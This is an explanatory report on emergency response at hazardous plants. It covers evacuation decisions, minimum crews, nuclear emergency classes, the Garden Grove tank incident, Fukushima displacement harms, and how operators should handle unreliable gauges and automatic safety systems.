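Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), another summary of CSB's report, adds that an alarm signaled the wrong valve's movement, but operators acknowledged it because they expected a similar valve to open. Shell had no exclusion zone around the furnace because it did not regard the work as a startup or an abnormal situation. Rescuers had to free a contractor from an elevator beside the furnace.

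In the reactor example, warning the workers, getting them moving and walking 300 meters took eight minutes, so six minutes would have been too short even if someone had spotted the mistake at once. When a planned step could cause an explosion that quickly, the site has to clear the area before taking it. CSB (2022) identified a related problem at a Kuraray plant, listing the presence of nonessential workers during startup and upset conditions as a safety issue.

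An exclusion zone would have protected people but not the furnace. Shell already knew that gas could flow backward and cause a fatal explosion. It relied on 11 administrative controls, which worked only if people knew and followed them. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) recommends an engineered control that prevents this backflow in every furnace operating mode.

### The crew that stays

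OSHA's rule on emergency action plans requires procedures for employees who stay to operate critical equipment before they evacuate, but it does not specify how many should stay. A site can work out its minimum crew by listing the actions still needed to reach a safe state, removing those that equipment can do automatically or by remote command, and assigning the rest to named jobs. Each job needs a location, protective equipment, a way out and a time to leave.

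In the reactor example, someone who needs five minutes to walk clear and wants a two-minute margin must leave by minute 8. The supervisor should not send an outside operator to open the cooling bypass after minute 3, because reaching and opening it takes five minutes. The console operator can stay longer if the control room can withstand the blast. If it can't, the operator should start the emergency shutdown and leave, and someone at a remote station should watch the cooling.

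Nuclear plants can't send everyone away after a trip, because the fuel still needs cooling. US rules generally require a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. When the reactor is shut down but still contains fuel, the minimum falls to one of each.

A crew can lose control of a reactor without leaving the control room, as happened in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed from a room beneath the control room into the reactor building, and the flame ignited the foam seal. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost its emergency cooling systems, and the operators used pumps intended for other purposes to keep the core covered with water.

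A 1971 design rule called for equipment outside the control room that could shut a reactor down. After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC's 1980 fire protection rule, Appendix R, required older plants to have a shutdown method independent of any area where one fire could disable all the usual ones. Many plants use a remote shutdown panel with its own gauges and controls. Transfer switches disconnect the wiring to the control room so that a short circuit there cannot interfere. The crew must be able to bring the reactor to a cold, stable condition within 72 hours. Appendix R also requires enough operators for this work to be on site at all times, not counting the fire brigade.

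A crew may abandon a control room because people can no longer survive there or because its controls no longer work. For the first case, a fire-risk method published by the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute in 2005 assumes that operators leave when the heat six feet above the floor reaches one kilowatt per square meter, roughly enough to hurt bare skin. They are also assumed to leave when smoke sinks below six feet and is too thick for them to see a reflective object half a meter away. These assumptions are for calculating risk, and a crew that waited for such conditions might struggle to find the door. Operators should trip the reactor before they leave, because nobody will be controlling it while they walk to the remote panel.

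### Following a machine to the exit

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building during a simulated fire. The robot first led each volunteer to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, it went into the wrong room on the way. Researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the robot pointed toward an unfamiliar exit at the back, all 26 followed it, although they had come in through a door marked with exit signs.

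In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture, and most volunteers still did not leave the way they had come in. A hidden researcher drove the robot, so the experiment measured people's trust, not the robot's ability to find a route. Most volunteers were students in a university building, and some may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe.

A 2017 study by Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner had a different result. Participants had to escape from a virtual maze and could choose whether to use a robot guide. After the robot had performed poorly, their reported trust in it fell by 53%, and people with less trust were much less likely to use it again. The smoke, the time pressure or the presence of a real machine may explain why the volunteers in the hallway behaved differently. Even if a system has failed before, a site can't count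 on people to reject its bad directions in an emergency.

Guidance can also fail because people don't notice it. In experiments at the University of Greenwich, Edwin Galea and colleagues found that only 38% of people in an unfamiliar building noticed an ordinary exit sign in front of them, compared with 77% for a sign with flashing, moving lights. Everyone who noticed the ordinary sign followed it. More noticeable guidance will therefore save time when the route is safe, but it will lead more people into danger when the route is wrong. Automated signs need current readings from smoke and gas detectors along the route, and the incident commander needs a way to change the signs. Drills should teach workers a second exit and tell them they may use it if they see that the recommended route is blocked.

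### Keeping the people who can help

An early evacuation can remove people who might have stopped or limited the accident. This happened to some extent at Fukushima Daiichi. On March 15, 2011, after a loud noise and an alarming pressure reading at Unit 2, about 650 people left for a neighboring nuclear plant and about 70 stayed. Nobody recorded the pressure in Unit 2's containment for about four hours, during which it fell sharply.

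Keeping all 720 people at the plant would have exposed hundreds who had no task at that moment. The site needed a way to keep reading a few essential gauges, either remotely or with a small crew working in turns.

Staying close does not always help to stop an accident. In November 2023, a furnace at the Marathon renewable fuels plant in Martinez, California, overheated, and an operator went to turn off some of its burners by hand. A tube ruptured while he was nearby, and he suffered third-degree burns over much of his face and body, according to Safety+Health's *Investigation of chemical facility fire prompts call for improved heater safeguards*. KMCO expected its workers to stop a release immediately, but they lacked the equipment to do so from a safe place. CSB concluded that isolating a release quickly and protecting workers "should not be mutually exclusive", Safety+Health reported. Valves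 that operators can close remotely make both possible, as the acid dump at Philadelphia did.

Many plants still have valves that someone must turn by hand, and the crew at Vandellós saved their reactor's cooling partly by doing so. A supervisor should send someone to do this only if the action is likely to work, the person has suitable protection, and there is enough time to get there, finish and leave. When it is time to leave, the person should go even if the valve is still open.

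No list of essential staff will include everyone whose knowledge turns out to matter. A maintenance worker may remember that someone left a plate loose, or an engineer may recognize an odd pressure reading. They can share this from a safe muster point if it has a radio link to the control room and a display of the plant's readings, and if the person taking the headcount asks whether anyone knows something the crew should hear.

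## When should the public be moved, and who decides?

A site manager can order everyone off the site but usually has no authority over people who live outside the fence. The site's staff normally judge how serious the accident is and recommend a protective action, and a public authority decides whether to order it. The staff know how fast the reactor is heating up, while public officials know which roads are open, where the hospitals are and how long a neighborhood takes to empty.

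### The sequence at an American nuclear plant

Staff at American nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes. The least serious is an unusual event, in which the plant may have become less safe but nobody expects a release that would affect the public. In an alert, safety has declined substantially, or may have, and any release should result in doses far below the level at which federal guidance recommends action. In a site area emergency, functions needed to protect the public have failed or probably will, but doses beyond the site boundary should not exceed the federal guideline.

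The most serious class is a general emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) defines it as actual or imminent substantial damage to the reactor core, such as melting, with a possible loss of containment, or an attack in which the staff lose physical control of the plant. The crew decides which class to declare using the plant's list of emergency action levels, such as a particular radiation reading or a loss of all power. The federal guideline for evacuation or sheltering is a projected dose of 10 to 50 millisieverts over four days.

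Federal rules give the plant 15 minutes to declare an emergency class once the readings are available, and another 15 to notify state and local governments. If it declares a general emergency, the plant should include its recommendation for protecting the public in that notice. A governor or an incident commander then decides. One commenter told the NRC that officials have 15 minutes to do so, and the alert system must be able to reach essentially everyone nearby in about 15 more. If each step took all the time allowed, people would hear the warning an hour after the first readings and would still have to pack before leaving.

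The notification limit is based on a 1975 study of reactor accidents in which a release could begin within 30 minutes. In such an accident, responders could meet every limit and still warn people half an hour too late. More recent studies indicate that a release would take longer to begin, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is considering whether the timing of decisions should depend on the type of plant.

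Officials begin protective actions within a planning zone about 10 miles in radius as soon as the plant declares a general emergency, without waiting for a measured release. The shift manager usually makes the first declaration, and that judgment has more influence than the word "recommend" implies. Officials may order evacuation, sheltering or a combination, such as moving the people closest to the plant first while others stay indoors and off the roads. They may also hand out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine but does not protect the rest of the body.

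### The proposal to shrink the planning zone

On July 1, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed smaller zones for many reactors in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a broad revision of its licensing rules. A zone would generally extend between about 2 and 10 miles, but could end at the site boundary for a reactor with less than 300 megawatts of thermal power. Applicants would no longer have to submit state and local response plans, though they would have to consult those governments and describe the consultation. Before an existing plant could apply for a smaller zone, state, local and tribal authorities would have to agree.

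The NRC argues that the 10-mile distance reflects analyses from the 1970s, and that later studies show severe accidents developing more slowly and releasing less radioactive material. It also wants officials to reserve automatic evacuation for the most severe accidents. When there is time, they would base their decisions on plant conditions and dose estimates.

To support a smaller emergency zone, the NRC cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which recommends a precautionary zone of only 3 to 5 km around a large reactor. But this comparison leaves out the IAEA's second zone, which reaches 15 to 30 km and in which authorities prepare for urgent protective actions. Officials could still act outside a smaller American zone, and the NRC expects emergency plans to support that. But they would have fewer arrangements ready there and would have to improvise routes, transport and places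 for hospital patients.

The comment periods for this and other NRC proposals fell in July and August, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the commissioners should review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The 10-mile zone stays in force unless they adopt it. In a separate rulemaking, the agency is considering a petition, listed in its *Petition for Rulemaking Dockets for 2020*, to require that protective actions do more good than harm.

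### Chemical sites and the fire service

American chemical plants have no national scale of emergency classes and no comparable series of 15-minute deadlines. The first senior fire officer to arrive often becomes the incident commander and decides how far to clear the area. The officer can consult the plant's staff and the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a government handbook that lists initial distances to clear for common chemicals.

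Letting the officer decide is faster than consulting a governor, and a chemical release may leave no time for anything else. But the officer may never have dealt with the chemical, while officials near a nuclear plant regularly rehearse for an accident there. Rules that require planning for accidental releases can also leave out a dangerous site. California's toughest rules do not cover methyl methacrylate, CalMatters reported after a tank of it forced about 50,000 people from their homes.

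### Garden Grove, May 2026

The tank belonged to GKN Aerospace, a British company that makes aircraft windows and canopies at a plant in Garden Grove, California. The plant is next to homes and an elementary school. The tank held 6,000 to 7,000 gallons of methyl methacrylate, a flammable liquid that hardens into clear acrylic plastic. The hardening reaction gives off heat and can accelerate out of control, so the liquid has to stay cool.

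On Thursday, May 21, the tank overheated and vented vapor through its relief valve. TJ McGovern, interim chief of the Orange County Fire Authority, later said the cooling had stopped for unknown reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cooling system at chemical tanks likely failed, forcing mass O.C. evacuations*. Crews cooled the tank from outside and began removing the liquid, and officials lifted the first evacuation order. Then a damaged valve stalled the removal. On Friday, officials reissued the order, according to the local news site New Santa Ana (2026), and 13 school campuses and facilities closed.

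These two orders explain why news reports give different dates for the evacuation. WPXI, a television station, dated it to Thursday, while the Los Angeles Times and Baker, in *GKN under fire as catastrophe averted in California*, dated it to Friday. Friday is the better date for the long evacuation of about 50,000 people.

The Los Angeles Times' *Industry was warned for years about chemical ‘runaway’ dangers* reports that crews wanted to pump in a chemical to stop the reaction, but the liquid had apparently hardened inside the valves, so they could neither add anything nor drain the tank. The temperature rose from 77°F on Friday to 90°F on Saturday and at least 100°F on Sunday. The gauge went no higher than 100°F, so nobody knew the true peak. The tank began to bulge, and officials feared a boiling liquid expanding vapor explosion, in which a tank bursts and its hot liquid turns to vapor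 almost at once, often with a fireball. Crews sprayed the tank from unstaffed hoses so that nobody had to stand beside it.

On Sunday, responders found a crack that had released some of the pressure. After checking the tank overnight, they announced on Monday that a catastrophic explosion was no longer possible and reduced the evacuation zone. About 16,000 people still could not go home on Tuesday. By then, crews had stripped insulation from the tank to cool it more directly, and the temperature was down to about 92°F. They planned to turn off one of the two water supplies, watch for a rise in temperature, and then try the other. Officials had lifted all the evacuation orders by Thursday, May 28, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace company behind Garden Grove chemical leak scare faces court cases* (2026).

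Investigations have since established only part of the cause. Federal agents searched the plant on June 10, according to Weber and Bellisle's *FBI seizing evidence at California plant where chemical tank overheated* (2026). More than three months after the evacuation, the county district attorney ended a criminal investigation and began negotiating a civil settlement, including a $100 million claims program, according to CBS News' *GKN Aerospace establishes $100 million damages claim program over chemical tank crisis* (2026). In November, New Santa Ana's *Months after toxic chemical crisis, GKN wins approval to resume limited operations* reported that authorities had confirmed a runaway reaction in the tank, but this does not explain why the cooling stopped. Regulators cleared a different tank for use on November 17, after GKN had repaired its pressure-relief equipment and restored the system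 that supplies the reaction-stopping chemical.

Moving the nearest residents was justified, even though the tank did not explode. An ordinary house offers little protection from a blast, the tank was getting hotter each day, and nobody could have counted on the crack that relieved the pressure. It is harder to judge whether all 50,000 people had to leave. The Los Angeles Times reported that the potential blast damage zone contained dozens of homes, a school and some businesses, with a risk of fire across many city blocks. Most evacuees probably lived outside the area where officials expected blast damage. Whether they could have sheltered in place depends on how far fire and vapor might have spread. WPXI reported that, as of that Monday, authorities had not defined what a catastrophic explosion might mean.

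In hindsight, officials lifted the first order too soon. The temperature had fallen, but crews had not emptied the tank or restored its own cooling. Turning off the hoses one at a time was a better test, because it could show whether the liquid would stay cool without them. Even the later return carried some risk. Andrew Whelton, an environmental engineer at Purdue University, told WPXI that the tank would be considerably safer only at about 60 to 70°F, but people began going home when it was at 93°F.

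### A misread number at Three Mile Island

The evacuation advice at Three Mile Island came from a misunderstood radiation reading. On the morning of March 30, 1979, two days after the accident began, workers released radioactive gas while transferring it between tanks. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour (12 millisieverts) directly above the plant. Staff at NRC headquarters had just calculated that a release from the gas tanks could expose people on the ground nearby to the same dose rate. When they heard the reading, they assumed it had been taken off the site and that it confirmed their calculation, so they recommended an evacuation to state officials.

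The gas was far more dilute by the time it reached anyone on the ground. Calling the control room to ask where the helicopter had been would have exposed the mistake. The recommendation also bypassed the usual division of work, because it came from a distant regulator rather than the people running the plant.

Governor Richard Thornburgh did not order the evacuation. He advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors that morning and consulted the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie. Shortly after noon, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave and closed schools in the area. The advice to leave covered a few thousand people, but a telephone survey for the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles had left.

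The choice of groups had a medical basis, since fetuses and small children are more sensitive to radiation. But families usually travel together, and parents of a seven-year-old had little reason to think the danger stopped at preschool age. Residents had also heard contradictory statements for two days. Geographers later used the term "evacuation shadow" for departures by people who had not been advised to leave. In a real release, those extra cars could have blocked the people closest to the plant. The Kemeny commission found that the radiation doses were too small to have much effect on physical health and that the main health effect was mental stress.

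### What the evacuation did at Fukushima

The Japanese government widened the evacuation zone around Fukushima Daiichi from 3 km on the evening of March 11, 2011, to 10 km early the next morning and 20 km that evening. Some people moved several times within days. Hospitals inside the zone had to find vehicles and free beds at other hospitals after the earthquake had damaged roads and telephone lines.

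At Futaba Hospital, about 4.5 km from the plant, patients who could walk left by bus on March 12 with most of the staff. More than 200 people remained there and at a nearby care home. On March 14, some of them rode buses for about ten hours, covering roughly 230 km, to a high school that had no equipment for treating them. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that at least 60 patients and residents from hospitals and care homes in the 20-km zone had died by the end of March. In a 2012 *Lancet* paper, Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues attributed such deaths to cold, dehydration and the worsening of existing illnesses.

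The harm continued for years. Japan's Reconstruction Agency counted 2,348 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture up to the end of 2024. Local authorities linked these deaths to the disaster's indirect effects, such as interrupted medical care and long stays in shelters, and most of the victims were elderly. The total includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all the deaths. But neighboring Miyagi Prefecture, where the tsunami killed several times as many people, had only about 930. Longer displacement in Fukushima probably explains much of the difference.

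The United Nations committee that studies radiation effects has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation from the accident. But leaving reduced people's doses, so the evacuation should be judged against the harm radiation would have done if they had stayed.

Staying indoors also has a time limit. On March 15, the government told people between 20 and 30 km from the plant to shelter, and that instruction stayed in place for weeks. Food, fuel and medicine ran short because drivers were reluctant to enter the area. On March 25, the government encouraged people there to leave voluntarily.

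### Comparing the harms

Officials can compare the expected deaths from moving people with those from keeping them indoors. Let *p* be the probability of a release and *m* the chance that the move itself kills a person. If the release happens, let *s* be the chance of death for someone who stayed indoors and *r* the chance for someone told to leave, who may still be on the road. Moving is safer when

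*m* + *pr* < *ps*.

If *s* is greater than *r*, this is the same as

*p* > *m* / (*s* − *r*).

In an invented case, 10,000 healthy residents live near a plant that has a 10% chance of releasing toxic gas. If it does, the gas would kill one in 1,000 of those indoors, compared with one in 5,000 of those told to leave. The journey itself would kill one person in 100,000. Staying indoors leads to an expected 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 death. Moving leads to 0.1 expected deaths from the journey and 0.2 from the gas, or 0.3 in total. Moving has the lower expected death toll if the chance of a release is above 1.25%.

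The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Expected deaths indoors | Expected deaths if moved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| The chance of a release is 1% | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Gas reaches people in traffic, and 3 in 1,000 of those told to leave die | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Displacement lasts for months, and 1 in 1,000 die from it | 1.0 | 10.3 |

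A tenfold error in the probability of a release barely matters in the second row, because the two totals are almost equal. Timing matters more. If people are likely to be in traffic when the gas arrives, moving them is worse than keeping them indoors at any probability, since a car leaks more air than a house. As with workers on the site, officials should check that there is time to clear the area before they debate how likely the release is.

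In the last row, most of the harm comes from keeping people away, which is a separate decision from moving them. An official can order a quick evacuation and let people return within days if no release occurs. If a release has contaminated the area, officials have to choose between exposing people to some additional radiation and keeping them away longer.

The answer also depends on who is moving. Suppose 100 frail hospital patients face the same 10% chance of a release. A release would kill five in 1,000 if they stayed indoors and one in 1,000 if they had been told to leave, but a hurried bus journey would itself kill three in 100. Sheltering leads to 0.05 expected deaths and moving to about three, and sheltering would still be safer if the release were certain. If ambulances and nurses cut the danger of the journey to one in 1,000, moving becomes safer when the chance of a release is above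 25%. The type of hazard also matters. If the threat is instead an explosion that would kill half the patients in the building, staying leads to five expected deaths, and even the hurried bus journey is safer.

Michio Murakami and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2015, using real data from three nursing homes near Fukushima Daiichi. They estimated that residents and staff lost about 11,000 days of life in total because of the hurried evacuation, and that they would have lost about 5,800 days if everyone had instead received 100 millisieverts of radiation. The study covered few people, and most of them were old. Radiation-induced cancer usually takes years to develop, so the balance would be different for a school.

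### Whether to order early

An early evacuation order gives people time to leave before a release, and waiting for proof can use up that time. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, Soviet authorities took about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat, while radioactive material fell on its residents. People who leave early can also take medicines, collect relatives and travel in daylight.

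Large evacuations are often safe. In 1979, after a train carrying chlorine derailed in Mississauga, Canada, authorities moved more than 200,000 people, including hospital patients, and nobody died. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied evacuations from many kinds of hazard and found that they had saved lives and reduced injuries. Those studies did not examine what happened to people who stayed away for a long time.

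Thomas McKenna, who filed the petition on protective actions in 2020, argued that long displacement can do more harm than the accident. He estimated that displacement after a representative general emergency could cause 12 times as many deaths among the public as radiation would, and 15 times as many among elderly people in care homes. The NRC said such deaths are hard to estimate precisely but agreed that prolonged displacement may kill more people than radiation. It did not accept that its guidance leads to excessive evacuation.

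Opponents of the petition wanted stronger evacuation plans. One told the NRC that sheltering was too uncertain to replace evacuation and that the agency should give more weight to thyroid cancer and to the effects of radiation on women, children and fetuses. This objection is strong for families with young children, who can usually travel safely and whose children are most at risk from exposure. It is weaker for bedridden patients, for whom the journey may be more dangerous than the radiation.

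Evidence is mixed on whether precautionary orders reduce trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false alarms. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two 1996 hurricanes and found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little effect on whether people left for the second. A chemical evacuation burdens a household much as a hurricane evacuation does, but people can see a hurricane on the news for days and may find its danger easier to believe.

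Conflicting information may damage trust more than caution does. The Los Angeles Times reported that fire officials at Garden Grove described the tank venting vapor, while the county's health officer said no fumes or vapors had come from the incident. Federal air monitors had detected no toxic chemicals, but Whelton pointed out that a monitor far from the tank could miss them. The health officer could have said that the tank had vented some vapor and that monitors had not found harmful levels in the neighborhood.

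The burden of an early order depends on how many people it covers and how long it lasts. At Garden Grove, if 34,000 people were away for three days and 16,000 for six, the second order kept people from their homes for a total of about 200,000 person-days, and the claims program amounts to $2,000 for each evacuee. A smaller first zone would have reduced that burden, and officials could have expanded it if the tank got hotter, provided there was time to clear the next streets.

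For most hazards, the best early evacuation order covers healthy people close to the site and gives them time to get clear. Hospitals and care homes near a plant need a separate plan, with staff who will stay, several days of supplies, a way to shut off the ventilation, and other hospitals that have already agreed to take their patients. If the building can't protect the patients from the hazard, their transfer has to start before the general evacuation fills the roads. The evacuation order should also say when it will next be reviewed and what condition must be met before people can go home, such as a tank temperature that stays steady for a set number of hours with the hoses off.

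## What should operators do when they cannot trust the automation?

The responders at Garden Grove knew that their gauge could not read above 100°F. Operators are worse off when a reading is wrong but looks normal. The fault may be in a sensor, in the controller that uses it, or in the safety instrumented system that should act when the others fail. The crew has to work out what is happening and decide whether to let the equipment keep acting on data that may be false.

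### Telling a bad reading from a bad process

A strange reading means that something is wrong with either the instrument or the process. To find out which, operators need evidence that is independent of that instrument. A second sensor is the quickest source if it has its own connection to the vessel and its own wiring. Ideally it also works on a different principle, so that the same dirt or ice can't disable both. If the two sensors disagree, operators need a third to help them judge which is wrong.

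Operators also need evidence of the equipment's actual state. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. After that accident, the NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979) told plants to identify other signs that a relief valve was open, such as a rise in the temperature of the pipe leading away from it, which escaping hot fluid would warm. The bulletin also said that operators should not base a decision on one reading when another could confirm it.

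Operators can also check a reading with a material or heat balance, because whatever enters a vessel must either leave it or build up inside. If the temperature sensor on the example reactor sticks at 80 °C, the controller leaves the cooling valve where it is. Cooling water normally enters at 20 °C and leaves at 26 °C. If it now leaves at 27 °C with the flow unchanged, it is carrying away a sixth more heat. Since heat leaves in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and the cooling water, the mixture must be near 90 °C. The check depends on a single degree, so it needs an accurate thermometer on the outlet.

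A mass balance is easier to do. If a storage tank with a floor area of 300 square meters is filling at 300 cubic meters an hour, the level should rise one meter an hour. If the gauge shows 9 meters at 2:00 a.m. and still shows 9 meters at 2:15, when it should show 9.25, then either liquid has stopped arriving, it is leaving as fast as it arrives, or the gauge has stuck.

The operator checks the flow meters. The one on the incoming pipeline still shows 300 cubic meters an hour, and the one at the outlet shows zero. Either a gauge is stuck, there is a leak, or a valve is sending the liquid to another tank. The operator should stop the delivery in all three cases, and can do so before knowing which is true.

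The time available starts at the last good reading, not when someone notices the problem. If the tank overflows at 12 meters and the flow has not changed, it will overflow at 5:00, so an operator who notices the flat line at 4:15 has 45 minutes left. If the flow rose to 450 cubic meters an hour at 3:00, the tank will overflow at 4:20, and the operator has only five minutes.

An outside operator can find the actual level by measuring it by hand or reading a gauge mounted on the tank. The operator has to go well before the calculated overflow time, because anyone who goes after it may walk into vapor. The workers who died at La Porte had gone to deal with what they thought was a routine pressure problem.

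### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, although it had a level gauge and a separate switch to prevent this. *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's major-hazard regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, explains how both failed.

Petrol began flowing into Tank 912 by pipeline at 6:50 p.m. on December 10. At 3:05 a.m., the gauge reading stopped rising. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used that reading, so none could sound. The supervisors in the control room relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. Their single screen could fully display only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

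The independent switch should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded an alarm. It had a lever for testing, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterward. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and they did not fit it. Without it, the lever could drop to a position that disabled the switch.

Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5:37 a.m. It formed a white cloud about 360 meters across, which tanker drivers and passersby noticed before the control room did. At 6:01, someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The fire burned for five days.

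A mass balance could have exposed the stuck gauge. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), petrol was arriving at 550 cubic meters an hour, and the tank should have been full by 5:20 a.m. Every half hour added 275 cubic meters, nearly 5% of the tank's capacity, while the reading stayed the same. But the supervisors could not see the pipeline's flow rate, or even whether it was running. Someone elsewhere controlled it, and the supervisors did not know that the flow rose to 900 cubic meters an hour shortly before the explosion. They also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data.

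The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, so supervisors had plenty of warning that it was unreliable. They sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. The Competent Authority pointed out that an unreliable gauge or a disabled switch made the site more dependent on the other device. A site that knows one of them is faulty should stop filling the tank until someone has tested the other.

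### Restarting after an unexplained trip

At Buncefield, the protection system failed to act. The opposite problem is a trip with no obvious cause, when operators can be tempted to blame the equipment and start up again, as happened at the Saudi petrochemical plant attacked with the Triton malware in 2017.

The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the attackers put malware on the safety controllers so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing normal. The malware instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reported that the first shutdown came on a Saturday evening in June. The plant restarted, and nobody recognized an attack until the second shutdown, on August 7.

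Accounts differ on who missed the problem in June. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the August attack, said the supplier, Schneider Electric, had diagnosed a mechanical failure in June and should have investigated what was happening in the plant. Schneider said the owner had removed the main processors from one safety system and sent them to its laboratory. Cutting their power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could test only whether they worked. It found no fault and returned them.

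A clean test should have increased suspicion, because it made the harmless explanation, a broken component, less likely and the dangerous ones more likely. In an invented example, engineers think there is a 90% chance that a broken component caused a trip, a 9% chance that the process really did cross a limit, and a 1% chance of tampering. They test the component with a method that finds 95% of such faults, and it passes. The chance that a broken component caused the trip falls to about 31%, while the chance of a real process problem rises to about 62% and the chance of tampering to about 7%.

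The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor after its automatic shutdown system had failed, even though evidence of the failure was available. On February 22, 1983, low water in a steam generator triggered an automatic trip signal at Unit 1, but neither of the two circuit breakers that should have shut down the reactor responded. An operator tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so it shut down as expected and the staff did not notice the failure. Three days later, during another startup, the automatic trip failed again, and an operator tripped the reactor by hand after about 30 seconds.

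Dircks (1983) told the NRC's commissioners in *Salem Restart Status Report* that plant staff discovered the first failure only on February 26, when they looked again at a computer printout of the sequence of events. According to Lochbaum (2012) in *Fission Stories #106*, the NRC fined the owners $850,000 for starting the plant with faulty trip breakers.

In July 1983, in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*, the NRC told every reactor owner to make sure the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood" before restart. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* sets out what this involves. Reviewers establish the root cause and the order of events, check that the major safety systems responded within their limits, and preserve the physical evidence. A senior member of the operating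 staff and an engineer must both agree to the restart. If either refuses, the plant stays shut down until a separate committee has reviewed the shutdown.

Reviewers would have caught the first failure at Salem if they had checked the safety equipment as well as the cause of the shutdown. At the Saudi plant, the most useful step would have been to copy the controllers' memory before anyone disconnected them. Other industries can adopt these steps, although a chemical company may find it harder to keep a plant idle while it looks for a cause. If the search fails, the reviewers should at least state which explanations they have ruled out and what would protect the plant if one of the remaining explanations were true.

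### Should the crew obey the protection or override it?

Accidents support two conflicting rules. Three Mile Island suggests people should leave automatic protection alone, because the crew cut back cooling that would have saved the core. Other accidents suggest people should take control when a machine acts on false data. In October 2018 and March 2019, software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor on each aircraft indicated that the nose was too high. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The second crew switched off the motor that the software was using, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand.

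The two rules are easier to reconcile in a process plant, where the control system and the safety instrumented system are separate. If a stuck sensor leads the example reactor's controller to reduce the cooling, the operator should switch that loop to manual and open the cooling valve. The automatic trip stays in place. This works only if the operator has another way to follow the temperature, such as the heat balance, and enough time to use it. An operator with no reliable measurement can't run the reactor by hand and should shut it down.

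Operators should be free to start the protective system's actions but rarely to cancel them. Some older reactors started emergency cooling automatically only if both the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer were low. At Three Mile Island, the level had been misleadingly high. In its bulletin, the NRC therefore told operators of Westinghouse reactors to start the cooling by hand if the pressure fell to its limit, whatever the level gauge showed.

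The requirements for stopping the high-pressure cooling pumps were much stricter than those for starting them. Once low pressure had started the pumps, the crew had to leave them on until either both low-pressure pumps had been delivering enough water for 20 minutes, or the high-pressure pumps had run for 20 minutes and the water throughout the cooling loops was at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. If the water later came within 50 degrees of boiling, the crew had to turn the high-pressure pumps back on. The temperature condition directly addresses the mistake at Three Mile Island because it shows whether the water is close to boiling, which the level gauge could not show.

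Arithmetic supports treating the decision to stop the process differently from the decision to cancel an automatic trip. Suppose the automatic system misses one real emergency in 100, the operator misses one in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If either can stop the process and neither can overrule the other, it keeps running only when both miss the danger, which happens in one emergency out of 1,000. If the operator can also cancel a trip, the operator's judgment decides every case, and the process keeps running in one emergency out of ten. The safer rule causes more needless shutdowns, since either can also stop the plant by mistake.

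Operators are most likely to cancel a trip when it seems to make no sense. At the Saudi plant, a crew who saw normal readings would have had a persuasive reason to keep the plant running, even though its safety controllers were compromised.

An override can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. The NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) describes plants where staff had overridden a signal in order to vent the containment building during normal operation. The override unintentionally disabled the automatic closing of the vent valves. The control room had no continuous indication of this, and the operators did not know.

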